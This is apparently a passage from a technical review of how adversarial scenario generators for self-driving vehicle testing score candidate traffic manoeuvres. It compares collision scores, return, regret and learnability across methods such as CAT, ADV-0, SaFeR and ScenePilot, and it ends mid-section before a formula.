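# Scoring Scenarios in Adversarial Testing of Self-Driving Vehicles: Hand-Written Rules, Learned Models and Simulator Runs

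## The search for failures and the score it depends on

Adversarial testing of a self-driving vehicle is a search, in simulation, for traffic situations in which the vehicle crashes, leaves the road or stops making progress. A program takes a piece of recorded traffic, changes how one of the other road users moves, and keeps the changes that make the vehicle perform worst. Developers use the resulting situations to test vehicles before release and, increasingly, to train them. The program ranks thousands of possible changes by a score, usually an estimate of how well the vehicle would perform after each change. If the score is inaccurate, the program selects the wrong changes and can miss failures.

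Driving on real roads produces too few dangerous moments for this purpose. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite a figure from Waymo, the robotaxi company, of 210,000 kilometres on average before an accident. At 50 km/h, that is 4,200 hours, or nearly half a year of nonstop driving, for a single example. They add that such situations are dangerous to test on the road. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that natural driving data alone is not enough for training.

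Generators can produce many situations, but these can be unrealistic. If a truck appears from nowhere in front of the vehicle, they will always crash, and the developer learns nothing from the crash. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, calls balancing criticality and plausibility the central challenge of the field. Many generators therefore start from a model of how people drive and pick the most harmful of the futures that are likely under that model.

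### The search loop

The *ego* is the self-driving vehicle under test, together with its policy, the program that turns observations into steering, throttle and braking. The *adversary* is the other road user whose behaviour the generator changes. The *context* is the map and the starting state of the traffic, which stay fixed. A *candidate* is one proposed future path for the adversary in that context.

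*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set-up that later work has largely kept. It loads 500 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, into MetaDrive, a lightweight open-source driving simulator. The first second of each scene is fixed, and the other eight can be changed. The adversary is the one road user that the dataset marks as relevant to the ego. DenseTNT, a neural network that forecasts where vehicles will go, proposes 32 candidate trajectories for it, each with a probability. Using only one adversary is a simplification, which Zhang and colleagues defend by arguing that most accidents involve two parties.

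The search then runs as a loop:

1. Draw a context from the library of scenes.
2. Let the generator propose candidates.
3. Score every candidate.
4. Keep the most harmful one, or draw one at random with odds that favour harmful ones.
5. Run the ego through the chosen candidate in the simulator and store the path it drove.
6. In some systems, retrain the generator on the scores.

CAT leaves out the last step, so its 32 candidates come from the same forecasting network throughout. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, which includes that step. Its generator learns from pairs of candidates, labelled by which one scores as worse for the ego. An error in the score therefore leads to the wrong candidate being picked and also shifts what the generator proposes later.

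A *rollout* is a full run of the ego through a candidate, with the ego free to react. The loop needs one rollout per context, at step 5. The scoring methods differ in whether they also need rollouts at step 3.

### Testing a finished ego, training a changing one

When the ego is already trained, its policy stays fixed throughout the search, and two drives per context are enough. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to test end-to-end driving models, which plan a path from camera images. In the first drive, the surrounding vehicles replay the recording while the platform stores the ego's path. The platform then scores 32 candidates against that path and runs the best one in a second drive, where the ego can respond. Because the stored path comes from the model under test, the attack is tailored to how that model drives. ADV-0's test procedure has the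 same two stages.

The ego changes with every training update, so its stored paths become outdated. CAT therefore keeps only the last five drives in each context. Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit of updating the attacks by training egos on 400 scenes and testing them on 100 others. In adversarial traffic, an ego trained without an adversary crashed in 43.3% of drives, and one trained on attacks generated once, before training began, crashed in 37.0%. When CAT regenerated the attacks against the current ego, the rate fell to 28.2%, so more than half of the improvement came from the updating. The adversarial test used CAT's own generator, which favours the ego trained on it, but the order was the same in unmodified recorded traffic, where the crash rates were 19.9%, 17.2% and 13.4%.

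### The return and the min-max objective

What the ego tries to maximise, and the adversary to minimise, is the *return*: the sum of the ego's rewards over one drive. In symbols,

$$J(\pi_\theta, \psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the ego's policy with parameters $\theta$, $\psi$ stands for the parameters of the generator, $R_t$ is the reward at time step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. The discount $\gamma$, 0.99 in ADV-0's training, makes later rewards count slightly less. The expectation is there because neither the candidate nor the ego's actions need be the same on every run. Adversarial training sets the two sides against each other:

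$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\psi \in \Psi}\; J(\pi_\theta, \psi)$$

The inner part searches for the generator that lowers the current ego's return, and the outer part searches for the ego that does best against that generator. Testing a finished ego uses only the inner part, with $\theta$ fixed.

The set $\Psi$ restricts the generator to plausible traffic, but some plausible scenarios may still be impossible to escape. Mei and colleagues warn that an unconstrained adversary tends towards such scenarios, where the return is very low whatever the ego does. The ego then learns nothing about avoiding accidents and may become overcautious. They tested candidates from the unmodified DenseTNT with a rule-based expert driver that knew the adversary's future path, and the expert failed on about 4% of them. Even this small share matters, because a search for the lowest return will select such candidates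 when they turn up.

### One reward in full

In ADV-0 the reward at each step is

$$R_t = (d_t - d_{t-1}) + 0.1\,v_t + 10\,[\text{arrived}] - 10\,[\text{collision}] - 10\,[\text{off road}]$$

Here $d_t$ is the ego's position along its route and $v_t$ is its speed. The first term is the ego's progress since the previous step. Each bracket equals 1 on the step where its event happens and 0 otherwise. Any of the three events ends the drive.

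*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* calls the speed term small but gives no unit for $v_t$, and the term's size depends on that unit. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the simulator's standard version of the term divides the speed by a maximum of 80 km/h, which keeps the term at or below 0.1 per step. If $v_t$ were in metres per second, 0.1 $v_t$ would equal the distance covered in one 0.1-second step, so the term would double the reward for progress.

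In the small version, ignoring the discount, an ego that drives an 80-metre route at a steady 10 m/s gets 80 points for progress, 3.6 for speed and 10 for arriving, or 93.6 in all. If it hits the adversary after three seconds, it gets 30 for progress and about 1.4 for speed, and loses 10 for the collision, which leaves 21.4. Most of the difference is the 50 points of progress it missed, while the missed arrival bonus and the collision penalty together account for 20. An ego that brakes to a halt after three seconds and never moves again ends with 31.4, only ten points more than the one that crashed, so a low return doesn't prove there was a collision.

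Designers choose the constants differently, even within one simulator, so returns from different papers are not on the same scale. MetaDrive by default subtracts 5 for a crash in its standard environment and 1 in its environment for recorded traffic, while Zhang and colleagues give 1 for a collision and 10 for leaving the road.

### A formula, and a drive to apply it to

A score has two parts, a formula and a source for the drive to which the formula applies. The reward above is a hand-written formula that computes a number from the paths of the ego and the adversary. The calculation is the same whether the ego's path is one it drove earlier in the same context (a *cached ego path*), one that a network predicts, or one that the simulator produces in a rollout.

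Zhang and colleagues make the separation explicit. They rank candidates by a product of three probabilities:

$$P(Y^{\text{adv}} \mid X)\;\cdot\; P(Y^{\text{ego}} \mid Y^{\text{adv}}, X)\;\cdot\; P(\text{collision} \mid Y^{\text{ego}}, Y^{\text{adv}})$$

with $X$ for the context and $Y$ for the two future paths. The first factor is how likely the candidate is in ordinary traffic. The middle one, which they call "ego estimation", is the source of the drive: how the ego would move, given the candidate. The last is the formula, a check for whether the two paths collide. For the middle factor they consider a known or learned model of the world, a network that forecasts reactions, and recordings of the ego's latest drives. They chose the recordings, because a network trained on natural traffic gives a badly biased forecast of a half-trained ego.

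The experiments support this choice. On 100 test scenes, attacks built on M2I, a network that forecasts interactions, succeeded against a trained ego 19% of the time, only slightly more than the 14% for unmodified traffic. CAT succeeded in 62% of scenes with one recorded drive as the source and in 69% with five. M2I and CAT differ in more than the source of the drive, so the source may not account for the whole gap between 19% and 62%. The comparison between one drive and five is better controlled because the method is otherwise the same.

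The split matters because people tend to confuse whether rules or a network compute the score with whether anyone simulated the drive. The *oracle return*, the return measured in a rollout, is a hand-written formula applied to a simulated drive. A learned formula can be applied to a cached path. Mei and colleagues, for example, train a network to predict the ego's success from states in an earlier policy's drive through the same scenario. A score can be wrong because the formula leaves out something the ego's reward includes, or because the ego would no longer make that drive.

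### Egos that react and egos that do not

An ego vehicle that follows a cached path cannot brake in response to traffic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* shows how much this matters by comparing collision rates for an ego that replays a human driver's logged path and two that respond to traffic. One of these two uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a hand-written controller. The other learned to drive by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward.

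| Source of the adversary's path | Replayed ego | IDM ego | Learned ego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, no attack | – | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| CAT | 90.1% | 43.1% | 36.8% |
| ADV-0 | 91.1% | 45.8% | 40.7% |

When the ego can respond, collisions fall by between just under 50% (ADV-0 against IDM) and 59% (CAT against the learned ego). Some of the remaining collisions would have happened anyway. Compared with unmodified traffic, ADV-0 raises the collision rate by about 27 percentage points for IDM and 24 for the learned ego. These rates also do not transfer between papers. Using a single recorded drive, Zhang and colleagues reported success rates of 71% and 62% for CAT against their own IDM and trained egos.

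The first evaluation phase of *SaFeR* (2026) reports a collision rate against a replayed ego, which does not react. Such a rate shows that the generator can make two paths meet at the same place and time, but it is no evidence of how well the ego drives. However, according to *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), most methods that alter recorded scenes to attack a planner run the ego in closed loop, where it reacts.

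The adversary can also react to the ego vehicle. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), it replans at every time step. Its path isn't fixed in advance, so candidates can't be ranked by scoring their paths before the drive.

### Why not simulate everything

Rollouts would determine both parts of the score at once, but scoring every candidate this way takes a large number of them. With 32 candidates in each of 20 contexts, a single pass takes 640 rollouts. ADV-0's evaluation repeated that pass at four points in training for each of five random seeds, for a total of 12,800. A single pass over the 400 training scenes would also take 12,800, and the results would describe the ego only as it was before its next update. One pass is manageable in a light simulator such as MetaDrive, which runs at up to 1,500 frames per second, but repeating it after each update is much harder. Both the ADV-0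 work and Mei and colleagues call full simulation of every candidate computationally prohibitive.

With five cached ego paths per context, scoring the same 640 candidates takes 3,200 comparisons between pairs of paths and no simulator steps. A context that the ego has never driven needs one warm-up rollout in recorded traffic, so 20 new contexts need only 20 rollouts.

A *rule-based proxy* applies a hand-written formula to cached ego paths. This takes very little computation but misses any reaction those paths do not contain. A *learned reward model* is a neural network trained on past drives to predict the return or a related score. Its accuracy depends on how closely the new candidates and the current ego resemble those in the past drives. A *simulator rollout* lets the ego respond to the candidate and measures the oracle return, but it needs a full run for each candidate.

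## Choosing what the score should measure

Developers must decide what the score should estimate before they choose between a formula, a network and a simulator run. It can measure how close the adversary comes to hitting the ego, how much reward the ego loses, or how much worse the ego does than the best possible driver. Each choice leads the search to different failures, and some lead it to crashes that no driver could have avoided.

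### Collision scores

The simplest score is the smallest gap between the two vehicles during the drive:

$$d_{\min} = \min_t \, d\left(Y^{\text{ego}}_t,\, Y^{\text{adv}}_t\right)$$

The search keeps the candidate with the smallest gap. Time-to-collision also accounts for speed by dividing the gap by the rate at which it shrinks, so a 20-metre gap closing at 10 m/s gives two seconds. Other generators use the probability of a collision. CAT does this in the last factor of its product, and *SaFeR* defines its goal as the scenario $S$ that maximises $P(\text{collision} \mid S)$.

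The case for scoring collisions is that everyone agrees what a collision is and that it is a failure. The score needs no reward constants, and a high value is easier to interpret than a low return, which can come from stopping as well as from crashing. If testers need to know before release whether the vehicle hits things, a collision score measures that directly.

Gap and time-to-collision can still fail to reflect danger. *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an ego vehicle that is planning to change lanes when an extra vehicle appears nearby. The closest distance, time-to-collision and collision outcome may all stay the same, but the ego has fewer ways to escape.

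One remedy is to add a term for how much the adversary forces the ego to change its behaviour. In a simple form,

$$\text{score} = C + w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert Y^{\text{ego}}_t - \bar{Y}^{\text{ego}}_t \right\rVert$$

where $C$ measures closeness to collision, $\bar{Y}^{\text{ego}}$ is the path the ego would have driven without the attack, and $w$ sets the balance. A candidate that forces an emergency stop now scores well even if the vehicles never touch. The generator SEAL combines two scores of this kind and predicts both with a neural network.

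### The full return

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* argues for scoring everything in the ego's reward, not only collisions. An adversary that looks only for collisions isn't optimized to find other failures, so the ego may become good at avoiding one type of crash but remain weak elsewhere. When the target is the return $J$, a failure is any drive with $J$ below a chosen threshold. The examples include egos that stall at intersections or drift from their route without hitting anything.

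The same work derives what an ideal adversary would do if it had to lower the return while staying close to normal traffic. It would choose candidates with probability

$$P^*(Y^{\text{adv}} \mid X) \;\propto\; P_{\text{prior}}(Y^{\text{adv}} \mid X)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{J(\pi_\theta, Y^{\text{adv}})}{\tau}\right)$$

The first factor keeps the candidate close to ordinary traffic, as in CAT's product. The second replaces the collision probability and grows as the return falls. A smaller $\tau$ concentrates the choice on the candidates with the lowest returns.

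In practice, ADV-0 loses much of the difference between the two targets because it estimates the return from cached ego paths. Each cached path fixes the ego's progress, its arrival and any departure from the road, so a candidate can change the estimate only by hitting the ego, which brings the penalty and ends the progress. On the 80-metre route driven at 10 m/s, contact after three seconds gives 30 − 10 = 20 points and contact after seven gives 70 − 10 = 60. ADV-0 therefore favours candidates that hit the ego on more of the cached paths and hit it earlier. A candidate that would make the ego stall without touching it scores the same as a harmless one. The stalls that ADV-0 produced were most likely side effects of the ego reacting to attacks chosen for contact.

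### How much the choice matters in training

The closest thing to a direct test compares egos trained with CAT to egos trained with a version of ADV-0 that does not retrain its generator. The experiment used six reinforcement learning algorithms, each with five random seeds, and 400 training scenes. It tested the egos on 100 unseen scenes in five environments: recorded traffic, and attacks from ADV-0, CAT, a generator called SAGE and a hand-written heuristic.

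| Training method | Reward | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 38.70 ± 1.97 | 0.320 ± 0.036 |
| CAT | 42.33 ± 1.47 | 0.279 ± 0.032 |
| ADV-0 without generator retraining | 42.74 ± 2.00 | 0.258 ± 0.031 |
| ADV-0 with generator retraining | 46.09 ± 1.33 | 0.240 ± 0.024 |

Each ± figure is a standard deviation over five seeds, averaged over the algorithms and environments. The reward gap between CAT and ADV-0 without retraining is 0.41, which is between a fifth and just over a quarter of a standard deviation. The crash gap is 0.021, which is about two thirds of a standard deviation.

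Each average pools 30 training runs. If those runs are independent and the algorithms vary by similar amounts, the difference in crash rate is about 2.6 standard errors and probably real, while the difference in reward is about 0.9 standard errors and could easily be chance. ADV-0 without retraining had the lower crash rate in all five environments, but CAT had a slightly higher reward in recorded traffic (46.52 against 46.41).

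Even the crash result is weak evidence that the score should measure the return. The estimated return depends only on whether and when the paths meet, and the two systems also use different rules to select an attack from the scored candidates. Retraining the generator made a much larger difference to reward, adding 3.35 points.

### Crashes that no driver could escape

Neither a collision score nor the return distinguishes a crash caused by the ego's mistake from one that no driver could have avoided. Suppose that in candidate A the ego brakes too late and crashes after three seconds, for a return of 21.4 under ADV-0's reward. A better driver would have let the adversary pass and earned a return of about 90. In candidate B, the adversary swerves into the ego after one second, and the crash is unavoidable, so every driver gets about 0.5. A search for either the lowest return or the earliest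 collision would pick B.

Candidate B is of little use for testing or training. A score therefore needs a term for avoidability, or the search needs a constraint that removes unavoidable cases.

Liu and colleagues build avoidability into the score by counting the ego's remaining options. They take $M$ standard driving plans, such as going straight or changing lanes, and check each for collisions:

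$$n(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left[\text{plan } m \text{ is safe in scenario } x\right]$$

Their generator edits scenarios by adding vehicles or changing their paths. Its reward rises as $n$ falls, but it receives a penalty if $n$ reaches zero, so the most dangerous acceptable scenario leaves the ego exactly one workable plan. This score also handles the lane-change example, because an extra vehicle that blocks a plan lowers $n$ even if it is never the closest vehicle to the ego.

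Liu and colleagues found that adding this risk score raised the collision rate from 7.1% to 7.8%. The gain is small compared with that from the editing actions, which had already raised the rate from 3.2% to 7.1%, and they report no spread for these figures. The count also depends on which plans are listed, since an ego with no safe standard plan may still avoid a collision by a manoeuvre that is not on the list.

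### Learning the boundary from recorded drives

*SaFeR* replaces the list of plans with a learned estimate of whether any escape exists. It starts from a function $h$ that equals −1 when the gap between the vehicles is above a small threshold and 16 when it is not. The value of a state $s$ is then

$$V^*_h(s) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{t}\, h(s_t)$$

The maximum picks the worst moment of a drive, and the minimum picks the policy that handles the situation best. If $V^*_h(s) \le 0$, at least one way of driving keeps the vehicles apart. The set of all such states is the *largest feasible region*.

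Running one fixed ego in the simulator would show only what that ego can escape, and a better driver might escape more. *SaFeR* therefore uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored drives without running new ones. It trains a network on 300,000 interactions collected with two driving models as the ego. A third of the interactions use a deliberately aggressive adversary. During training, an action that proves safer than the current estimate counts four times as much as one that proves less safe, which pulls the estimate towards the best driving in the data rather than the average.

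Twice per second, the adversary chooses a new move from the 20 most likely according to a traffic model. Lower scores are better. If a move keeps the ego inside the feasible region, its score is the distance between the vehicles. If it pushes the ego outside, its score is the estimated $V_h$ plus 50, so a move that leaves the ego an escape should always rank ahead of one that does not.

The evaluation on 1,000 Waymo scenes measured both the collision rate against a replayed ego vehicle and the solution rate, which is the share of scenarios that the reactive planner DiffusionPlanner gets through.

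| Generator | Collision rate | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 0.915 | 0.324 |
| FREA | 0.536 | 0.719 |
| SaFeR without the feasible region | 0.827 | 0.527 |
| SaFeR | 0.761 | 0.865 |

Removing the feasibility constraint raised the collision rate by less than seven points but cut the solution rate by 34 points. Most of the additional collisions were therefore of doubtful value.

The solution rate is a lower bound on avoidability, because a better driver might have succeeded where the planner failed. *SaFeR* concludes from ADV-BMT's low rate that most of its collisions are theoretically unavoidable, but the rate doesn't justify that conclusion. The comparison may also favour SaFeR, because the network learned the region partly from DiffusionPlanner's drives.

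### Separating risk from physical limits

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the limit from physics. It looks for scenarios in a "boundary band", where an escape is physically possible but the ego fails to find it. Its generator computes two signals at every time step.

The signal for physical feasibility, $\sigma$, starts from the distance that vehicles need if both react instantly and brake as hard as they can. For two vehicles driving towards each other at speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$, with maximum braking $a_1$ and $a_2$, that distance is

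$$d_{\text{limit}} = \frac{v_1^2}{2a_1} + \frac{v_2^2}{2a_2}$$

At 15 m/s each, with braking of 7.5 m/s², they need 30 metres. Similar formulas cover vehicles moving in the same direction and sideways movement. The signal compares these limits with the actual gaps:

$$\sigma = 1 - \left\lVert \frac{\left(d_{\text{limit}} - g - l\right)_+}{d_{\text{limit}}} \right\rVert_p$$

Here $g$ is the gap and $l$ is the extra room available on the other axis before impact, such as room to steer when braking is not enough. The calculation treats the lengthwise and sideways directions separately, sets negative shortfalls to zero and combines the results into one number. When $\sigma < 0$, Ruan and colleagues consider the crash unavoidable by any combination of braking and steering.

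The risk signal, $\phi$, comes from a small network that estimates how close the ego is to failure. The network trains during the search on observed collisions, and a term based on the distance to the nearest adversary gives it feedback between these rare events. The generator then maximises total risk while keeping total feasibility above a threshold:

$$\max_\pi\; J_\phi(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_\sigma(\pi) \ge \varepsilon$$

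Here $\pi$ is the adversary's policy. An average over a whole drive could hide a few impossible moments among many harmless ones, so the method also checks each step. When feasibility is below the threshold or about to fall below it, the training update aims only to restore feasibility. Otherwise, the update optimizes only risk.

On SafeBench, a benchmark of eight traffic situations in the CARLA simulator, ScenePilot caused collisions in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the best competing method. The three egos in that test were weak drivers whose only inputs were the distance to the next waypoint, their speed, their rate of turning and whether a vehicle was in front. In a separate test on unprotected left turns, ScenePilot caused collisions in only 11% to 16% of runs against CARLA's Autopilot and two more capable planners. Averaged across seven egos, it still caused more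 collisions than the older generator KING, 49% to 38%.

Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned one ego on each generator's scenarios and tested it on routes it had not seen. Its crash rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2% with ScenePilot and to 13.4% with ChatScene. Training with ScenePilot led to far fewer crashes than ChatScene on lane changes (12.5% against 55%) but more with obstacles on a straight road (20% against 5%), with about 40 test cases per situation.

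An ablation supports using the feasibility and risk signals together, but it doesn't show that risk is a poor target. In red-light scenarios, the full method caused collisions in 93% of runs, the version with only the feasibility signal in 75%, and the version with only the risk signal in 37%. Both reduced versions maximised a separate objective based on time-to-collision. The risk signal served only as a cap that kept the ego vehicle short of predicted failure, so the risk-only version would be expected to cause few collisions.

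A scenario with $\sigma \ge 0$ can be physically possible to escape and still be unfair to the ego, because escaping it may require instant reactions and perfect braking, which no real vehicle has.

### The shortfall against the best driver

Avoidability can also be part of the target itself. The shortfall, usually called *regret*, is the difference between the best return anyone could achieve in a scenario and the return the ego achieves:

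$$\text{Regret}(Y^{\text{adv}}) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi, Y^{\text{adv}}) - J(\pi_\theta, Y^{\text{adv}})$$

In the earlier example, candidate A has a regret of about 69 and candidate B has a regret of zero, so the search now ranks A above B without a separate constraint.

Regret is hard to calculate because nobody knows the best possible return in a complex scenario. The return of a strong reference driver can be used instead, but this gives only a lower bound on regret. Researchers who generate training environments for other kinds of agent have mostly used approximations that need no reference driver. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the two most common ones in *No Regrets*.

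*Maximum Monte Carlo* replaces the best possible return with the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that environment, $R_{\max}$, and subtracts the agent's own forecast $V$:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\right)$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$. If the agent has never succeeded, $R_{\max}$ stays low and a solvable environment can appear to offer no room for improvement. *Positive value loss* averages how far results exceed the agent's forecast, counting only the steps where they do. Both depend on the quality of that forecast.

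Rutherford and colleagues tested the approximations on a simulated robot that uses distance sensors to reach a goal. They collected 2,500 maps, with the robot's success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and compared each map's scores with its success rate. On a solvable map where only reaching the goal earns a reward, regret is approximately one minus the success rate, so a good approximation should fall as success rises. Maximum Monte Carlo instead had a slight positive correlation with success. Positive value loss varied so much that it gave maps the robot had already mastered the same priority as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot's forecasts were poor because it saw so little of its surroundings.

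Regret itself still worked as a score. When they scored maps by one minus the measured success rate and allowed only solvable maps, training matched their best method. Without that restriction, the same score performed poorly because it gave impossible maps the highest scores. These are navigation tasks rather than traffic, but driving policies also have to forecast returns from partial observations, so a developer should check an approximation of regret before relying on it.

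ADV-0 does not use regret and relies instead on closeness to normal traffic to keep its attacks reasonable.

### Learnability

For training, the most useful scenario may be one the ego can sometimes handle. If $p$ is the ego's success rate in a scenario, Rutherford and colleagues define *learnability* as

$$p\,(1-p)$$

The first factor is the chance that the ego has a success to learn from, and the second is how much it can still improve. Their product peaks at $p = 0.5$ and is zero for scenarios that the ego always or never survives. It therefore excludes impossible scenarios without a physics model or a reference driver, but it also excludes solvable ones that the ego always fails.

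Their method runs the current agent on thousands of random environments, then trains it on a mix of those with the highest learnability and random ones. To measure robustness, they sampled 10,000 solvable environments and evaluated each agent on the ones where it did worst. Agents trained on environments chosen for learnability did better there than agents trained with the regret approximations.

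Mei and colleagues use the word differently. In their June 2026 paper, a learnable driving scenario is one that is both solvable and challenging for the current ego. Solvable means that some policy reaches a minimum safe return:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \phi') \ge \delta_{\text{safe}}$$

where $\phi'$ is the altered scenario. As a practical test, their rule-based expert must avoid a collision and complete at least 85% of the route. They then train the generator on pairs of candidates to prefer those the expert can solve. This cut the number of unsolvable candidates from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The scenarios remained dangerous, with an average minimum time-to-collision of 0.577 seconds, against 0.582 before. Because the expert knows the adversary's future path, however, the test can accept scenarios that an ordinary driver could not have anticipated.

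For the challenge, they predict the ego's success probability $\hat{p}$ and sample scenarios in proportion to $1 - \hat{p}$. This rule gives the highest weight to scenarios the ego always fails, which would get zero weight under $p(1-p)$. Favoring these scenarios is reasonable only because the generator has already removed nearly all the impossible cases, as in the restricted regret experiment with the robot.

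In recorded traffic, egos trained on CAT's attacks crashed in 15.95% of drives. Making the attacks solvable lowered this to 14.79%, a change smaller than the standard deviations of 1.30 and 2.57 points. Adding the sampling rule lowered it to 11.80%. Under attack, the crash rates were 35.77%, 33.27% and 31.37%, in the same order. The effect on training speed was larger. Bringing the crash rate in recorded traffic below 16% took 950,002 training steps with CAT's attacks, 692,842 with solvable attacks, and 564,274 with the sampling rule added.

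Learnability takes more drives to measure than a collision or a return, because a single drive gives an estimated $p$ of 0 or 1, and $p(1-p)$ is zero in both cases. With ten drives for each of 32 candidates in 20 contexts, one pass takes 6,400 rollouts. Rutherford and colleagues could repeat runs because their simulator was very fast, whereas Mei and colleagues use the predicted $\hat{p}$ instead.

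## Scoring with hand-written rules

The scoring method that needs the least compute compares a candidate with paths the ego has already driven in the same context and checks where the two vehicles would touch. CAT does this to find likely collisions, and ADV-0 extends the method to estimate the return.

### CAT's overlap rule

For each of the 32 candidates and each of the ego's last five drives, CAT steps through the eight seconds and looks for the first step at which the rectangular outlines of the two vehicles overlap. Zhang and colleagues turn the result for candidate $i$ and stored path $j$ into a collision likelihood:

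$$P^{\text{coll}}_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha^{k} & \text{if the first overlap comes at step } k \\ 0 & \text{if the outlines never overlap} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.99$. The candidate's score is then

$$\text{score}_i = P^{\text{adv}}_i \sum_{j=1}^{5} P^{\text{ego}}_j\, P^{\text{coll}}_{ij}$$

where $P^{\text{adv}}_i$ is the probability that the forecasting network gives the candidate and $P^{\text{ego}}_j$ is how likely the ego's policy was to drive path $j$. CAT runs the candidate with the highest score.

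Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2025) say in *SEAL* that CAT picks the candidate that collides with the most stored drives at the earliest step, or the one that comes closest to a collision if none collides. The formula is less strict. Steps are 0.1 seconds long, so the likelihood falls from 0.90 for an overlap after one second to 0.45 after eight. If all paths have equal weight, one collision after one second (0.904) scores slightly higher than two collisions after eight seconds (0.895). The candidate's own probability can outweigh both the number of collisions and their timing. For example, a candidate with a 30% probability that hits one stored drive outranks one with a 5% probability that hits all five at the same moment.

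The formula also gives zero to every candidate that misses all five drives, so ranking the misses by distance requires a separate rule. Zhang and colleagues compute the smallest gap between the outlines, which such a rule would need.

If CAT's formula is applied exactly as written, the weights $P^{\text{ego}}_j$ can let one stored drive determine the score. CAT computes each weight by multiplying the probabilities of all the actions the ego took on that drive. If the policy gives the actions on one drive 1.1 times the probability of those on another at each of 80 steps, the first drive's weight is $1.1^{80}$, or about 2,000, times as large.

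Zhang and colleagues also prove that looking for collisions is equivalent to looking for the lowest return, assuming that the ego always heads for its destination and that a collision ends the drive. Only a collision can then lower the return from its maximum. An ego that stops in front of a blocked junction breaks the first assumption.

On 100 test scenes, CAT took 0.66 seconds per scene with one stored drive and 3.34 seconds with five. STRIVE, an older generator that searches for each attack by gradient-based optimization, took 153 seconds per scene and succeeded slightly less often against a trained ego (66%, compared with 69% for CAT with five drives). At these speeds, 10,000 attacks would take about 9 hours with CAT using five drives and nearly 18 days with STRIVE.

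CAT's time grew fivefold with the number of stored drives, although the forecasting network only needs to run once per scene. Either the overlap checks take up nearly all the time, or the measured time includes other work that is repeated for each stored drive.

### ADV-0's store of ego paths

ADV-0 also keeps five paths per context. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* describes the store as a dictionary that maps each scenario's ID to a first-in-first-out queue, so a sixth path replaces the oldest. ADV-0 keeps each context's paths separate because each map has its own roads and coordinates, and comparing a candidate at one junction with a drive through another would produce meaningless overlaps.

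If the queue is empty, the warm-up drive in recorded traffic supplies the first entry, so the first scores in a new context are based on a single drive without an attack. Each later training drive in that context adds a path the ego vehicle drove while under attack, so the queue's contents gradually shift from normal to defensive driving.

The stored paths can be quite old. A training run lasts a million steps and a drive has at most about 80, so the run includes at least 12,500 drives, or about 31 for each of the 400 training contexts. On average, five stored paths for one context can span up to 160,000 steps, about a sixth of the run.

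Crashes cause another problem because they end the drive and leave a short path. If the ego crashed after 20 metres and the proxy runs to the end of that path, every candidate that misses the ego scores about 20, with no collision penalty. A candidate that hits the ego at the last moment scores 10. Scores from that path therefore barely distinguish dangerous candidates from harmless ones.

### From two paths to a number

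The proxy steps through a candidate and a stored ego path together. At each step it draws a rectangle around each vehicle from its centre, heading, length and width, then tests whether the rectangles overlap. The test uses the *separating-axis theorem*, under which two convex shapes are apart exactly when their projections onto some line do not overlap. For two rectangles, the proxy only needs to check the four directions parallel to their sides, two for each rectangle.

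Along a direction $u$, the shadow of a rectangle with length $l$, width $w$ and sides pointing along $e_1$ and $e_2$ reaches this far on either side of its centre:

$$r = \frac{l}{2}\,|u \cdot e_1| + \frac{w}{2}\,|u \cdot e_2|$$

The vehicles are apart if at least one of the four directions gives

$$|u \cdot (c_1 - c_2)| > r_1 + r_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are their centres.

A score that uses only the distance between two cars' centres can treat a collision and a clear gap as equal. Suppose each car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and their centres are 3 metres apart. If they drive side by side in neighbouring lanes, each extends 0.9 metres from its centre towards the other, which leaves a gap of 1.2 metres. If one car instead crosses directly in front of the other, the crossing car extends 0.9 metres towards the other's centre, and the other extends 2.25 metres forward. The total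 of 3.15 metres is more than the distance between the centres, and the cars also overlap across the road, so they have collided.

The test runs ten times per second of driving. Vehicles closing at 20 m/s move two metres closer between checks, so the test can miss a brief contact between their corners.

The proxy also converts the ego's position into a distance along the reference lane, $s_t$, and a distance to the side of it. It stops at the first of these events:

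- The rectangles overlap, which costs 10 points.
- The ego passes 95% of the route, which earns 10 points.
- The ego is more than 10 metres to the side of the lane, which costs 10 points.

Until then, each step adds the ego's progress since the previous step. These gains add up to the distance covered before the stop, so the score for one pair of paths is

$$\hat{R}(Y^{\text{ego}}, Y^{\text{adv}}) = (s_{\text{end}} - s_0) + 10\,[\text{success}] - 10\,[\text{collision}] - 10\,[\text{off road}]$$

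The estimated return of the candidate is the average over the $N$ stored paths:

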